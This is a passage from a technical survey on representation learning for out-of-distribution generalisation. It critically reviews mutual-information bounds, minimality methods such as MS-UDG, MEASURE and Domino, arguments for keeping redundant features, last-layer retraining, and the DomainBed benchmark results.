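2. Score each candidate by how similar its representation is to that of the first view.
3. Convert the scores to probabilities. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true partner.

With an ideal score, log N minus the average loss is a lower bound on the shared information. The loss can't be negative, so the estimate never exceeds log N, which is 8 bits with 256 candidates. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) treats this limit as a basic weakness of the method, and *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that natural images probably share more information than log N.

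A low loss therefore doesn't prove that a representation is sufficient. Suppose two views share 20 independent coin flips, and the encoder keeps ten of them. With 32 candidates, there is about a 3% chance that some wrong candidate matches on all ten. The average loss can be as low as 0.03 bits even though half the shared information is missing, so learning the other ten flips would barely reduce it.

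Researchers also disagree about whether the loss produces minimal representations. Federici and colleagues point out that maximising shared information does not require the encoder to discard anything, since copying the input preserves all the shared information. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* that contrastive training produces nearly minimal representations anyway, because everything it learns comes from the other view. The form of the similarity score probably matters. With a simple dot product, details missing from the other view make the true pair look less similar, so the encoder does better without them.

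Wang and colleagues tested this by adding penalties on unshared information to SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. Accuracy on seven datasets changed by less than 0.7 points, which fits their view that little was left to remove. However, they chose the penalty's weight by accuracy on the training dataset, which would favour a weak penalty if a strong one lowered that accuracy.

### When a task needs what the views don't share

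Wang and colleagues object to the multi-view assumption itself. If one view is the picture from a video and the other is its sound, the shared information may be enough to identify the person speaking, but not to track an object across the screen. For a later task T, they state that a minimal sufficient representation falls short by exactly the unshared part:

I(V₁;T) = I(Z_min;T) + I(V₁;T|V₂)

This also requires that T depend on V₂ only through V₁. If the views are independent coin flips and T records whether they differ, the left-hand side is 0 bits and the last term is 1 bit. For tasks that one view determines, the equation holds whenever a sufficient representation with no superfluous information exists.

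They also derive an upper bound on the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could reach from a representation, and the bound is higher for the minimal representation. A higher upper bound doesn't imply a higher error, but the minimal representation's error can't be lower if it is a function of the fuller one, because a classifier can ignore the extra information in the fuller one.

Their remedy is the opposite of a bottleneck. They add a reward for I(Z;V), for example by requiring the representation to reconstruct its input. They then freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier for each task:

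| Pre-training images | Task | SimCLR | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 objects | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | flowers | 42.8% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | traffic signs | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| STL-10 | traffic signs | 80.3% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet | flowers | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| ImageNet | traffic signs | 95.3% | 96.5% |

The extra information did not improve performance on the original task but helped a lot on some new ones, although the gains were much smaller after pre-training on ImageNet, which is larger and more varied. Longer contrastive training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on the other datasets. Rewarding I(Z;V) too strongly also reduced performance, so extra information helps only up to a point.

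These tests change the labels along with the images, and a new classifier learns from labelled examples of the new task. When a model has to tell cows from camels in a new country, by contrast, the task stays the same and the old classifier must work on the new images. The results are therefore strong evidence against discarding unshared information when the later task is unknown, but weaker evidence about a fixed task in a new domain.

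### MS-UDG: separate codes for content and style

Unsupervised domain generalisation combines the two problems. A model first learns from unlabelled pictures in several source domains, then from a small labelled sample of the same domains, and is finally tested on a domain it has never seen. *Disentangling Masked Autoencoders for Unsupervised Domain Generalization* separates variations such as colour schemes and textures from features that a classifier can't use to identify the domain. MS-UDG, the method in *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization*, attempts a similar separation without domain labels.

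Two views can share style as well as content, so MS-UDG splits the representation Z into a semantic code S and a variation code N, and trains them with three losses:

- An InfoNCE loss on Z keeps what the views share.
- A second contrastive loss draws the semantic codes of the two views together and pushes them away from the variation codes.
- A decoder reconstructs each view from its own variation code and the other view's semantic code.

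The reason for the last two losses is an identity. Let T be the true semantic content, which stands in for the unknown later task. Then

I(S;X|T) = I(S;N) + I(Z;X|T) − I(N;X|T)

if N contains nothing about T and S determines T. The left-hand side is the superfluous information in the semantic code. It shrinks if the two codes have less in common, or if the variation code absorbs more of the picture's style. Jeong and colleagues' separate code for nuisances relies on the same idea, but they have labels to check that the nuisance code doesn't reveal the class.

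The contrastive loss meant to lower I(S;N) only lowers the similarity between the codes, which need not lower their mutual information. If N = −S, the codes are as dissimilar as possible, but each determines the other. The paper's Proposition 4.1 states that this loss is never smaller than I(S₁;N₁) − I(S₁;S₂), which can't be true in general. If S₁ and S₂ differ by a little continuous noise and N₁ = −S₁, this lower bound is infinite, but the loss is finite.

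The theorem about error has a more basic problem. It bounds the Bayes error from Z by

1 − exp[−(H(T) + I(Z;X|T))],

with entropies in nats. The bound is lowest when there is no superfluous information, which is the argument for minimality. But even then it equals 1 − exp(−H(T)), or 86% for seven equally common classes, the same error as guessing at random. A constant representation, which has no superfluous information either, gets the same bound as a perfect one.

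The argument would still fail if the formula were corrected. All sufficient representations have the same Bayes error, because extra information doesn't make the best possible classifier less accurate. Minimality can therefore help only when examples are few or the domain changes, and the Bayes error on the source data doesn't measure either effect.

*Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization* bounds the error in the new domain by the source error plus a term Δ that includes the difference between the domains. It then analyses only the source error, because nobody can measure Δ during pre-training. A classifier that relies on grass has a source error of about 10%, and nearly all of its failure in a new country falls within Δ. The abstract's claim that sufficiency and minimality "directly" reduce out-of-distribution risk therefore doesn't follow from the theorem.

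The experiments have to carry the case instead. On PACS, the average accuracies on the unseen domain were:

| Training | 1% of labels | 5% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR V2 | 25.93% | 40.68% | 41.64% |
| BSS with SimCLR | 44.91% | 56.40% | 60.04% |
| MS-UDG, InfoNCE on Z only | 42.45% | 56.17% | 64.81% |
| adding the loss that separates the codes | 42.85% | 57.91% | 65.32% |
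| adding reconstruction instead | 44.77% | 57.72% | 67.40% |
| all three losses | 45.26% | 63.02% | 68.35% |

The two minimality losses together added 2.8, 6.9 and 3.5 points. These gains are useful but make up a small part of MS-UDG's lead over SimCLR V2. With 1% of labels, MS-UDG led by 19.3 points, of which 16.5 were present before either loss was added.

Much of the remaining lead probably comes from the augmentation. MS-UDG makes its pairs by altering the amplitudes of a picture's Fourier transform using those of another random picture, which may come from a different domain. This changes colours and textures while leaving shapes largely intact. Because the two views differ in style, ordinary contrastive learning already encourages the model to ignore style. BSS, which also standardises style with a Fourier method but has no variation code, came within 0.4 points of MS-UDG with 1% of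 labels. On DomainNet, a larger benchmark, the gap with 1% of labels was 0.2 points.

The backbone and its starting weights may also have contributed. MS-UDG uses a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and no ablation isolates the effect of either. In the comparison, ERM reached only 30.3% on PACS with all the labels, whereas Ruan and colleagues got 86.7% from ordinary training on the same benchmark, so the baseline must have had much weaker starting weights. MS-UDG itself reached 72.9% with all the labels, so its ranking is weak evidence of how it would compare with a well-trained supervised model.

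### MEASURE: a new sleeper as a new domain

*MEASURE* applies minimality to sleep recordings, assigning each stretch of a brain-wave recording to one of five stages, such as deep sleep or REM. Each person is a domain, and the second "view" is another recording of the same stage. The method uses the multi-view theory but is not unsupervised, because it needs class labels to form these pairs and also uses each sleeper's identity.

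Written out, its theorem on the domain invariance of minimal sufficient representations is

I(Z_min;D) ≤ I(Z_suf;D)

The proof treats Z_min as a function of Z_suf. The result then follows in one step from the data processing inequality. (The published proof takes a longer route through the second view, and one of its steps needs an extra assumption.)

The theorem allows the two sides to be equal. Suppose every picture has a mark unique to its country, and both views always come from the same country. The views share the mark, so the minimal representation must keep it, along with the full bit of domain information. Pairing views from different domains avoids this. *MEASURE* also adds a direct penalty on I(Z;D), so it doesn't have to rely on compression to remove domain information.

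With V_p as the paired recording, the loss is

λ₁ I(Z;V|V_p) + λ₂ I(Z;D) − I(Z;V_p).

The paper rewrites each term as a difference of entropies and sets λ₂ = 1, which cancels H(Z) and leaves

(λ₁ + 1) H(Z|V_p) − H(Z|D).

Lowering H(Z|V_p) pulls recordings of the same stage together, and raising H(Z|D) spreads out each person's recordings. To make both terms computable, the method replaces H(Z|V_p) with a bound based on the similarity between paired representations and estimates the gradient of H(Z|D) with a technique adapted from *MVEB*.

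Ordinary contrastive learning already pulls paired examples together. The penalty on superfluous information only strengthens this pull, and in the final loss λ₁ is absorbed into the weight on H(Z|D). The domain term is essentially what distinguishes the result from supervised contrastive learning. The final loss also pushes different stages apart, which tends to raise H(Z) again, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

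*MEASURE* applies this loss to several encoder layers. The reasoning is that lower layers capture the slow waves of deep sleep and higher layers the fast rhythms of wakefulness, so compressing only the last layer could improve results for some stages but worsen them for others.

The tests used recordings from 20 people (SleepEDF-20) and 62 people (MASS), and always held out some of them. The accuracies were:

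| Training | SleepEDF-20 | MASS |
|---|---|---|
| SleePyCo, the baseline | 86.2% | 88.0% |
| new loss on the last layer only | 85.9% | 87.9% |
| ordinary contrastive loss on several layers | 85.9% | 88.0% |
| new loss on the last two layers | 87.3% | 88.1% |
| new loss on the last three layers | 86.5% | 88.3% |

On its own, the loss for minimality and domain invariance did slightly worse than the baseline on both datasets. It helped only when combined with the use of several layers, adding 1.1 points on SleepEDF-20 and 0.3 on MASS. Averaged over the test groups, the combination reached 87.0% accuracy on SleepEDF-20 (standard deviation 1.0), compared with 85.8% (1.6) for the baseline. On MASS the difference was 0.4 points, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.9. The headline figures appear to come from two layers on one dataset and three on the other. If the test results guided that choice,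 the gains are somewhat overstated.

The paper reports that the method had the lowest superfluous and domain information of the four variants compared. The paper measured both with the same approximation that the loss uses, so a probe trained to identify the sleeper would have been a more independent check. A new person in the same dataset is also a mild change of domain.

### Keeping the domain and discarding the examples

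*Domain-Specific Data Synthesis for LLMs via Minimal Sufficient Representation Learning* (May 2026) presents Domino, a method for generating synthetic training text for language models. Domino starts from tens or hundreds of examples of a kind of text that is hard to describe, such as recent programming-contest problems, and has to produce many more of the same kind without copying the originals. Its representation should therefore keep information about the domain and discard the details of individual examples as nuisances.

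Domino represents the domain as a soft prompt, a sequence of 256 trainable vectors that precede the text in a frozen language model. One loss adjusts this prompt, D*, to make the reference examples as probable as possible. That alone can lead to copying. Domino therefore gives each example X_i a private prompt S_i of another 256 vectors, and adds the loss

−log [ p(X_i|D*,S_i) / Σ_{j≠i} p(X_j|D*,S_i) ],

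averaged over the examples. The private prompt has to make its own example probable and the others improbable, which encourages it to store what is peculiar to that example. After training, Domino throws the private prompts away and generates text from D* alone.

The paper argues that this drives shared information out of the private prompts, because they have limited capacity and the loss fills it with details that D* lacks. The argument works only if the private prompts are full. A contest problem is a few hundred words long, and 256 vectors of continuous numbers can probably hold far more than that. If so, nothing prevents D* and S_i from storing the same details.

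A further proposition is meant to guarantee diversity. Under it, D* yields more texts with probability above a threshold ε than an ordinary soft prompt does, if D*'s output has sufficiently higher entropy. Higher entropy is already a form of diversity, and the paper doesn't prove that training produces it. The proposition is also false as stated. If an ordinary prompt produces ten equally likely texts and D* produces a thousand equally likely texts, the entropy condition holds. But with ε = 0.01, all ten of the ordinary prompt's texts exceed the threshold and none of D*'s do.

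The experiments are more encouraging. Domino generated 80,000 programming problems and 40,000 exercises in predicting a program's output, had the same model filter and answer them, and fine-tuned the model's base version on the result. The test problems were newer than the reference examples. The percentages solved at the first attempt were:

| Task and model | Instruction-tuned model | Likelihood loss only | Both losses |
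|---|---|---|---|
| writing code, OpenCoder-8B | 10.00 | 10.15 | 12.63 |
| writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.88 | 15.74 | 17.31 |
| writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 23.35 | 21.62 | 24.75 |
| predicting output, OpenCoder-8B | 37.96 | 38.88 | 42.59 |
| predicting output, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.55 | 50.92 | 56.48 |
| predicting output, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 59.26 | 60.19 | 62.04 |

Adding the contrastive loss helped in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 5.6 points. The test sets were small, with 167 problems for writing code and 108 for predicting output. The largest gain over an instruction-tuned model, 4.63 points, amounts to five problems. The gain also depended on the weight given to the contrastive loss. With the 7B model, a weight of 0.25 gave 15.38% on writing code, no better than the likelihood loss alone. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 gave 17.31%, 17.58% and 16.58%.

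The generated texts suggest why the loss helps. One reference problem asks for a "k-avoiding array". With the likelihood loss alone, the model produced a problem about "k-subsequences" that reused the variable names n and k. With both losses, it produced problems about routes between airports, arithmetic sequences and palindromes. These samples came from regions far from the first model's output, so they show the range of what Domino can generate rather than its typical output. Synthetic problems were slightly less useful than the same number of real ones. Fine-tuning the 7B model gave 12.69% with synthetic problems and 13.47% with the originals, so Domino's advantage depends on being able to generate tens of thousands of problems.

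## The case for keeping redundant features

A training method can only discard features that look useless on the data it has. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, argue that selecting features early is therefore a mistake when the data will change. A feature that adds nothing in training because other features duplicate it may be the informative one after the shift. Nobody knows in advance which feature that will be, so they think it wise to keep them all.

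### Equivalent in training, different elsewhere

Their argument counts only information that a linear classifier can exploit. They avoid mutual information because, they point out, an encoder that copies its input maximises I(Z;Y), so this measure can't distinguish a useful representation from raw pixels. A representation Φ is a set of numerical features, and C(Φ) is the lowest expected loss a linear classifier on those features can reach under the training distribution.

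- Φ₁ contains information that Φ₂ lacks if adding its features lowers the loss: C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < C(Φ₂).
- Φ₁ and Φ₂ carry equivalent information if C(Φ₁) = C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) = C(Φ₂).

Their Theorem 3 states that any two representations with the lowest possible loss carry equivalent information. Combining them can't increase the loss, since the classifier can give the extra features zero weight, and can't reduce it, because each is already optimal.

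Whether features are redundant depends on the training distribution. If every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand, an encoder that keeps the animal's outline and one that keeps the background carry equivalent information about the label. This is no longer true in a country where cows also stand on sand, because the background doesn't reliably identify the animal there.

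A single training run does little to make a network learn both features. Once the network has learned one, the other no longer lowers the loss, so further training may not preserve it. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also tends to remove features that appear redundant.

### Weight decay and concatenation

Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, then froze it and trained a new linear classifier for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. The loss after transfer was much smaller in the other direction. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100, weight decay raised accuracy on that dataset from 70.4% to 76.8% and lowered accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 only from 78.9% to 75.9%. A network that has to separate 100 classes probably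 needs most of the features that are useful for separating ten.

Weight decay doesn't penalise I(X;Z), so this is only indirect evidence about compression.

The main experiment joins the features of several networks that differ only in their random seed. All were trained on ImageNet, and a new linear classifier then learned either the species in iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, or the classes of CIFAR-100:

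| Source of the features | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.58% | 37.91% | 73.23% |
| one network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.46% | 38.71% | 74.81% |
| four ResNet-50s trained together | 94 million | 75.62% | 41.89% | 74.06% |
| four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.15% | 46.55% | 78.19% |
| ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 million | 78.36% | 49.65% | 79.61% |

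The wide network and the ten separate ones differ by 0.1 points on ImageNet and by 10.9 points on iNaturalist. This is close to the theory's prediction that they would be nearly equivalent in training but differ widely elsewhere. The number of features can't be the whole explanation, because four separate ResNet-50s give the classifier as many features as the wide network does and still outperform it by 7.8 points on iNaturalist.

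Training four networks together helped much less, apparently because one of them learned nearly all the useful features. A linear classifier on that network alone reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet's training images, while classifiers on the other three reached 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%.

Another test suggests that training finds useful features and later drops them. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots from a single training run with a large step size, then trained a linear classifier on them to recognise five new bird species from one picture of each. The classifier reached 59.7% accuracy with the best single snapshot and 72.6% with all five joined together.

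Fine-tuning networks jointly can undo the benefit of combining them. The ten ResNet-50s reached 64.4% accuracy on iNaturalist when fine-tuned jointly, barely above the 64.2% for a single network. Fine-tuning each one separately and joining them afterwards gave 69.1%.

Training networks separately didn't always give better results. With SimSiam, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures, four small networks trained together on CIFAR-10 reached 64.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 63.1% for four trained separately.

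### New labels or a new domain

All of these tests change the labels, as the tests of contrastive features on flowers and traffic signs did. This makes the case for rich features much easier to make, because a variable that was irrelevant to the old task can be the label in the new one. Dittadi notes that training on many tasks doesn't remove the problem, since a representation sufficient for all of them may still be insufficient for the next one.

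Information that was irrelevant in the old domain does not necessarily become relevant in a new domain with the same labels. If the outline still determines the animal in a new country, an encoder loses nothing by dropping the background. Keeping redundant features matters for recognising cows when training could otherwise drop a *stable* feature, as in the tie. Vuong and colleagues' necessary condition likewise requires a representation to preserve the invariant information.

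Keeping the stable feature isn't enough either, because a classifier trained on the old domains still has to use it. Suppose the classifier receives k stable features and m shortcuts, each equal to +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel in training. The classifier with the smallest weights gives them all equal weight. If a new picture reverses all the shortcuts but none of the stable features, the score for the correct animal is proportional to k − m, so the classifier is right only if the stable features outnumber the shortcuts. Keeping extra features can therefore help even without data from the new domain, but it can also hurt if those features are shortcuts.

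Zhang and Bottou ran one test of this kind, on Camelyon17, which contains images of tissue from five hospitals. The task is always to detect tumours. They trained on three hospitals and tested on another, and the linear classifier on the joined features also learned only from the first three:

| Source of the features | Accuracy at the new hospital | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
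| one network | 66.6% | 9.8 |
| two networks | 74.3% | 8.0 |
| five networks | 75.0% | 2.7 |
| twenty networks | 76.5% | 0.5 |
| twenty networks, distilled into one | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Bonsai | 78.2% | 2.6 |

Bonsai, an earlier method, reweights the training data between runs to force the networks to find different features. It did best, which fits the idea that the variety of features matters, not just the number of networks.

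This result directly supports using richer features under a change of domain, but there is another possible explanation. Twenty noisy versions of the same feature are more reliable than one, so combining the networks could help even if none of them found anything the others missed. The experiment doesn't include an average of twenty separate classifiers, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The figure for one network also comes from an earlier paper, and its standard deviation of 9.8 points makes it an unreliable baseline.

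### Transfer that peaks during training

Zhang and Bottou blame the pruning of features, whereas Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022) blame information-theoretic compression in *Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and measured discriminability and transferability after every epoch. For discriminability, they checked how well the representation grouped test images by class. For transferability, they froze the network and trained a new classifier on STL-10 and CINIC-10, which have ten classes each.

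Discriminability kept improving throughout training, but transferability peaked around the middle and then fell. Cui and colleagues found the same rise and fall across four architectures and six target datasets. They also used a neural network to estimate I(X;Z), the mutual information between the inputs and their representations. The estimate declined later in training on both source and target images, while the estimated information about the target labels peaked and fell much as transfer accuracy did, a pattern they call over-compression.

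The fall in transfer accuracy is convincing because it doesn't depend on an estimate of mutual information. The explanation that the representation loses mutual information with the input is doubtful. The network is deterministic, as Cui and colleagues assume when they set H(Z|X) to zero, so Goldfeld and colleagues' objection to earlier compression experiments applies here too. More likely, images of the same class move closer together, which makes the details that distinguish them hard for a new classifier to extract.

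Their remedy, contrastive temporal coding, has two stages:

1. Train with the usual cross-entropy plus a contrastive loss that makes each image's representation identifiable among all the others. Save the resulting model.
2. Continue training with the cross-entropy plus a contrastive loss that makes each image's new representation identify its saved one.

With frozen ImageNet features, this raised accuracy slightly, from 62.5% to 63.7% on bird species, from 27.8% to 28.2% on aircraft models and from 66.1% to 66.4% on iNaturalist. Accuracy on the original task also rose, from 79.3% to 80.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 76.1% to 76.4% on ImageNet, so the trade-off seen in ordinary training isn't inevitable. But it reappeared when Cui and colleagues increased the weight of the first contrastive loss from 0.1 to 0.5. Transfer improved, while accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 80.1% to 79.4%.

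The transfer tests all involve new labels, so they say little about a fixed task in a new domain.

### A rich encoder with a selective classifier

The encoder can keep every feature, including the grass, as long as the classifier on top uses only the relevant ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) show in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this can work well. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network as usual, discards its last layer, and fits a new one on a small set of data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

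The set has to be balanced across groups, which are combinations of a label and a shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. An L1 penalty on the new layer's weights lets it drop irrelevant features altogether. This is still a form of minimality, but it applies to the classifier, and the features are selected using data that expose the shortcut.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
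|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird or landbird | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| hair colour | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| relation between two sentences | negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| toxic comments | mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut works, so they fall when the classifier stops using the shortcut. Group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels for all the training data, did about as well on the worst groups (91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%).

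Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on bird pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on mixed backgrounds but 94% on birds against plain grey, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The encoder had kept information about the bird although the background alone was enough to predict the training labels. That may be because the network started from ImageNet weights, which already contained features for birds.

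Without pretraining, the outcome depended on how hard the stable feature was to learn. Each picture in this test showed a simple handwritten digit, the shortcut, above the object to be recognised. When the digit always matched the label, a new linear classifier could still accurately identify the lower object if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the digit and label were mismatched in 1% of pictures, it could identify the cars and trucks too. So ordinary training sometimes fails to learn a redundant feature, as Zhang and Bottou warn, but a few exceptions in the data were enough to prevent this.

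Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran a similar test with the same labels in new domains. They trained networks with ERM on datasets from DomainBed, a suite of benchmarks for domain generalisation, and froze the features. They then fitted a linear classifier with labelled data from all domains, including the test domain, which they call "cheating" because domain generalisation doesn't allow it. This classifier beat the best methods of the time by roughly 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to a whole network trained on all domains, although the gap was about 5 points on a few datasets. The same method didn't ensure good results on pretrained features without fine-tuning, so a large number of features can't explain the result.

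This is the strongest evidence that ordinary encoders already keep the information needed for a new domain, and that the classifier is the weak point. It doesn't show how to find the right classifier without labels from that domain.

### The data that the last layer needs

Retraining the last layer had seemed to help even without balanced data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why. They first suspected neural collapse, an extreme form of compression in which all the training images of a class end up at nearly the same point. If so, held-out images, which don't collapse, could supply the missing variety.

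On four benchmarks, the predicted collapse of the features didn't occur, either within the usual training time or after more than three times as long. Hill and colleagues then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining gave clear gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. It gave no real improvement when the balance was equal, and did harm when it was worse. The methods that had seemed to work without group labels were rebalancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to pictures that the first model got wrong.

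Balanced data aren't always enough to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to medical data. It could raise worst-group accuracy, but the model remained susceptible to the shortcut. Selecting features also can't recover those the encoder never learned. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that if ordinary training learns some useful features poorly, later training with a method designed for new domains can hardly make up for it. The paper proposes alternating between learning new features, from the subsets of data with the largest errors, and retaining the old ones.

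A method from 2026 needs no group labels at all. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the fact that a linear classifier prefers features with a large variance. Let λₖ be the variance of the representation along its k-th principal direction, and vₖ the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance 1. Keeping the original weights small then means minimising

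Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ,

so a direction with 25 times the variance costs only a twenty-fifth as much. If the shortcut has the larger variance, the classifier leans on it. Whitening rescales all directions to variance 1 and removes correlations between them, which makes all the costs equal. This is nearly the opposite of the variance penalty in IB-ERM: it enlarges the weak features instead of shrinking the representation.

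Their theorem shows how much this can achieve. The stable feature is ±1 and the shortcut is ±γ, both with noise of relative size σ, and there are more irrelevant noise features than examples. If ρ is the training correlation between the label and the sign of the shortcut, the contributions to a typical score after whitening approach

(1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²) for the stable feature, and

ρσ² / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²) for the shortcut.

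The contributions no longer depend on the scale γ. With σ = 0.1 and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time (ρ = 0.8), the shortcut contributes 0.02 and the other feature 0.97, so the shortcut has almost no effect on the classifier's output. As the shortcut's accuracy approaches 100%, however, both contributions approach 0.50, and they cancel on any picture where the features disagree. Whitening can therefore reduce reliance on the shortcut when the training data contain exceptions to it, but not when the two features always agree.

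Whitening can also inflate directions that contain only noise, especially when there are about as many features as examples. Holstege and colleagues limit this by adjusting the estimated variances. They report better robustness on several standard benchmarks, and further gains when they added whitening to DFR.

### Large pretrained models

A large pretrained model starts with a rich representation, which is hard to keep during fine-tuning. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that, partway through fine-tuning, models pretrained on larger datasets do better on shifted data than their ordinary accuracy would predict. This advantage disappears by the time training converges.

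*Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) attributes this distortion to the new last layer, which starts out random. While that layer is learning, the layers below change to fit it. Kumar et al. therefore train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. This improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 1% on data like the fine-tuning data and by 10% on data that differed from it.

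*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) reports the same problem in JMP-L, a pretrained model of atoms and molecules. Fine-tuning JMP-L beat training from scratch by 16.9% on familiar data but by only 9.7% on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning also blurred the pretrained representation's distinctions between chemical elements and between different atomic surroundings, and it shifted the representations of unfamiliar data the most.

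Training can preserve redundant features by making them useful. Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Fine-tuning with Very Large Dropout*, fine-tune large pretrained models while randomly switching off more than 90% of the features at each step. Because any feature may be missing, having a duplicate lowers the training loss.

How much of a rich representation carries over to a new domain depends on how accurate the predictions need to be. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) trains linear probes on DINOv3, a large vision model, to predict properties such as the positions of animals in an artificial world, and tests them in a world with a different visual style. The correlation with the true values fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the new style, compared with 0.23 there for a network with random weights. Even after the probe's output was rescaled for the new style, it explained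 only 16% of the variance when transferring one way between the styles and 31% the other way. The directions the probe had found were still roughly right, but its predictions were far from accurate.

*Optimal Representation Size* (2026), a mathematical analysis of pretraining followed by linear probing, finds that some later tasks benefit from small representations and others from detailed, high-dimensional ones. But simply adding features can make results worse. *DeepfakeGenome* (2026), on tracing the origin of fake images, combines a model called Effort with other pretrained models. Adding standard CLIP gave worse results than adding a weaker version that sees the image's patches in shuffled order, and adding DINOv2 to other models lowered performance. The paper attributes this to redundancy and to features biased towards the domains seen in training. It recommends combining features that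 overlap as little as possible, such as fine texture from one model and image content from another.

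## How compression methods fare on shared benchmarks

A new method may beat ERM only because ERM was trained badly. On PACS, ERM scored 85.5% in the CaSN paper's tests and 30.3% in the MS-UDG paper's. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on the same datasets, with the same networks and the same amount of tuning, to remove such differences. Researchers now widely use its software, DomainBed.

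### Hiding one domain at a time

DomainBed started with seven datasets. Two contain handwritten digits whose domains are artificial (colours and rotations). The other five are:

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | photo collection | 4 | 5 | 10,729 |
| PACS | photo, painting, cartoon or sketch | 4 | 7 | 9,991 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product shot or everyday photo | 4 | 65 | 15,500 |
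| Terra Incognita | location of the wildlife camera | 4 | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | style, from photographs to quick drawings | 6 | 345 | nearly 600,000 |

For each dataset, DomainBed hides one domain, trains on the rest and measures accuracy on the hidden one. It repeats this for every domain and averages the results. Each method is tried with 20 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and penalty weight, per hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so their error bars include the variation due to random tuning. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

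Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) averaged 67.0% accuracy when they chose settings using held-out pictures from the training domains. CORAL did best at 67.2%, while DANN reached 66.4% and IRM 66.0%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever way they chose settings. Their ERM also beat the best published results they had found on four datasets, including Office-Home, where it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. They suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain this.

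The exact figures are hard to reproduce. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the published code and seeds generate different settings from those used for the published results. This affects individual scores more than the overall pattern.

### Choosing settings without target data

Researchers have to choose a weight for every penalty. Suppose one weight gives a classifier that relies on the grass and is right 90% of the time in the training countries, and another gives one that relies on a blurred outline and is right 85% of the time. If they choose the weight by accuracy on validation pictures from the training countries, they will pick the first, even if the second would work much better in a new country.

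Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains. This assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- *Leave-one-domain-out* hides each training domain in turn, picks the settings that do best on the hidden ones, then retrains on all of them. This assumes that the domains are a random sample from some larger population.
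- *Test-domain validation* uses labelled pictures from the target domain. It limits each method to 20 looks, one for each setting, and allows no early stopping. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid benchmark, because a real user wouldn't have those labels.

| Way of choosing | ERM, average | IRM, average | DANN, average | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 51.8% |
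| leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.2% | 36.3% |
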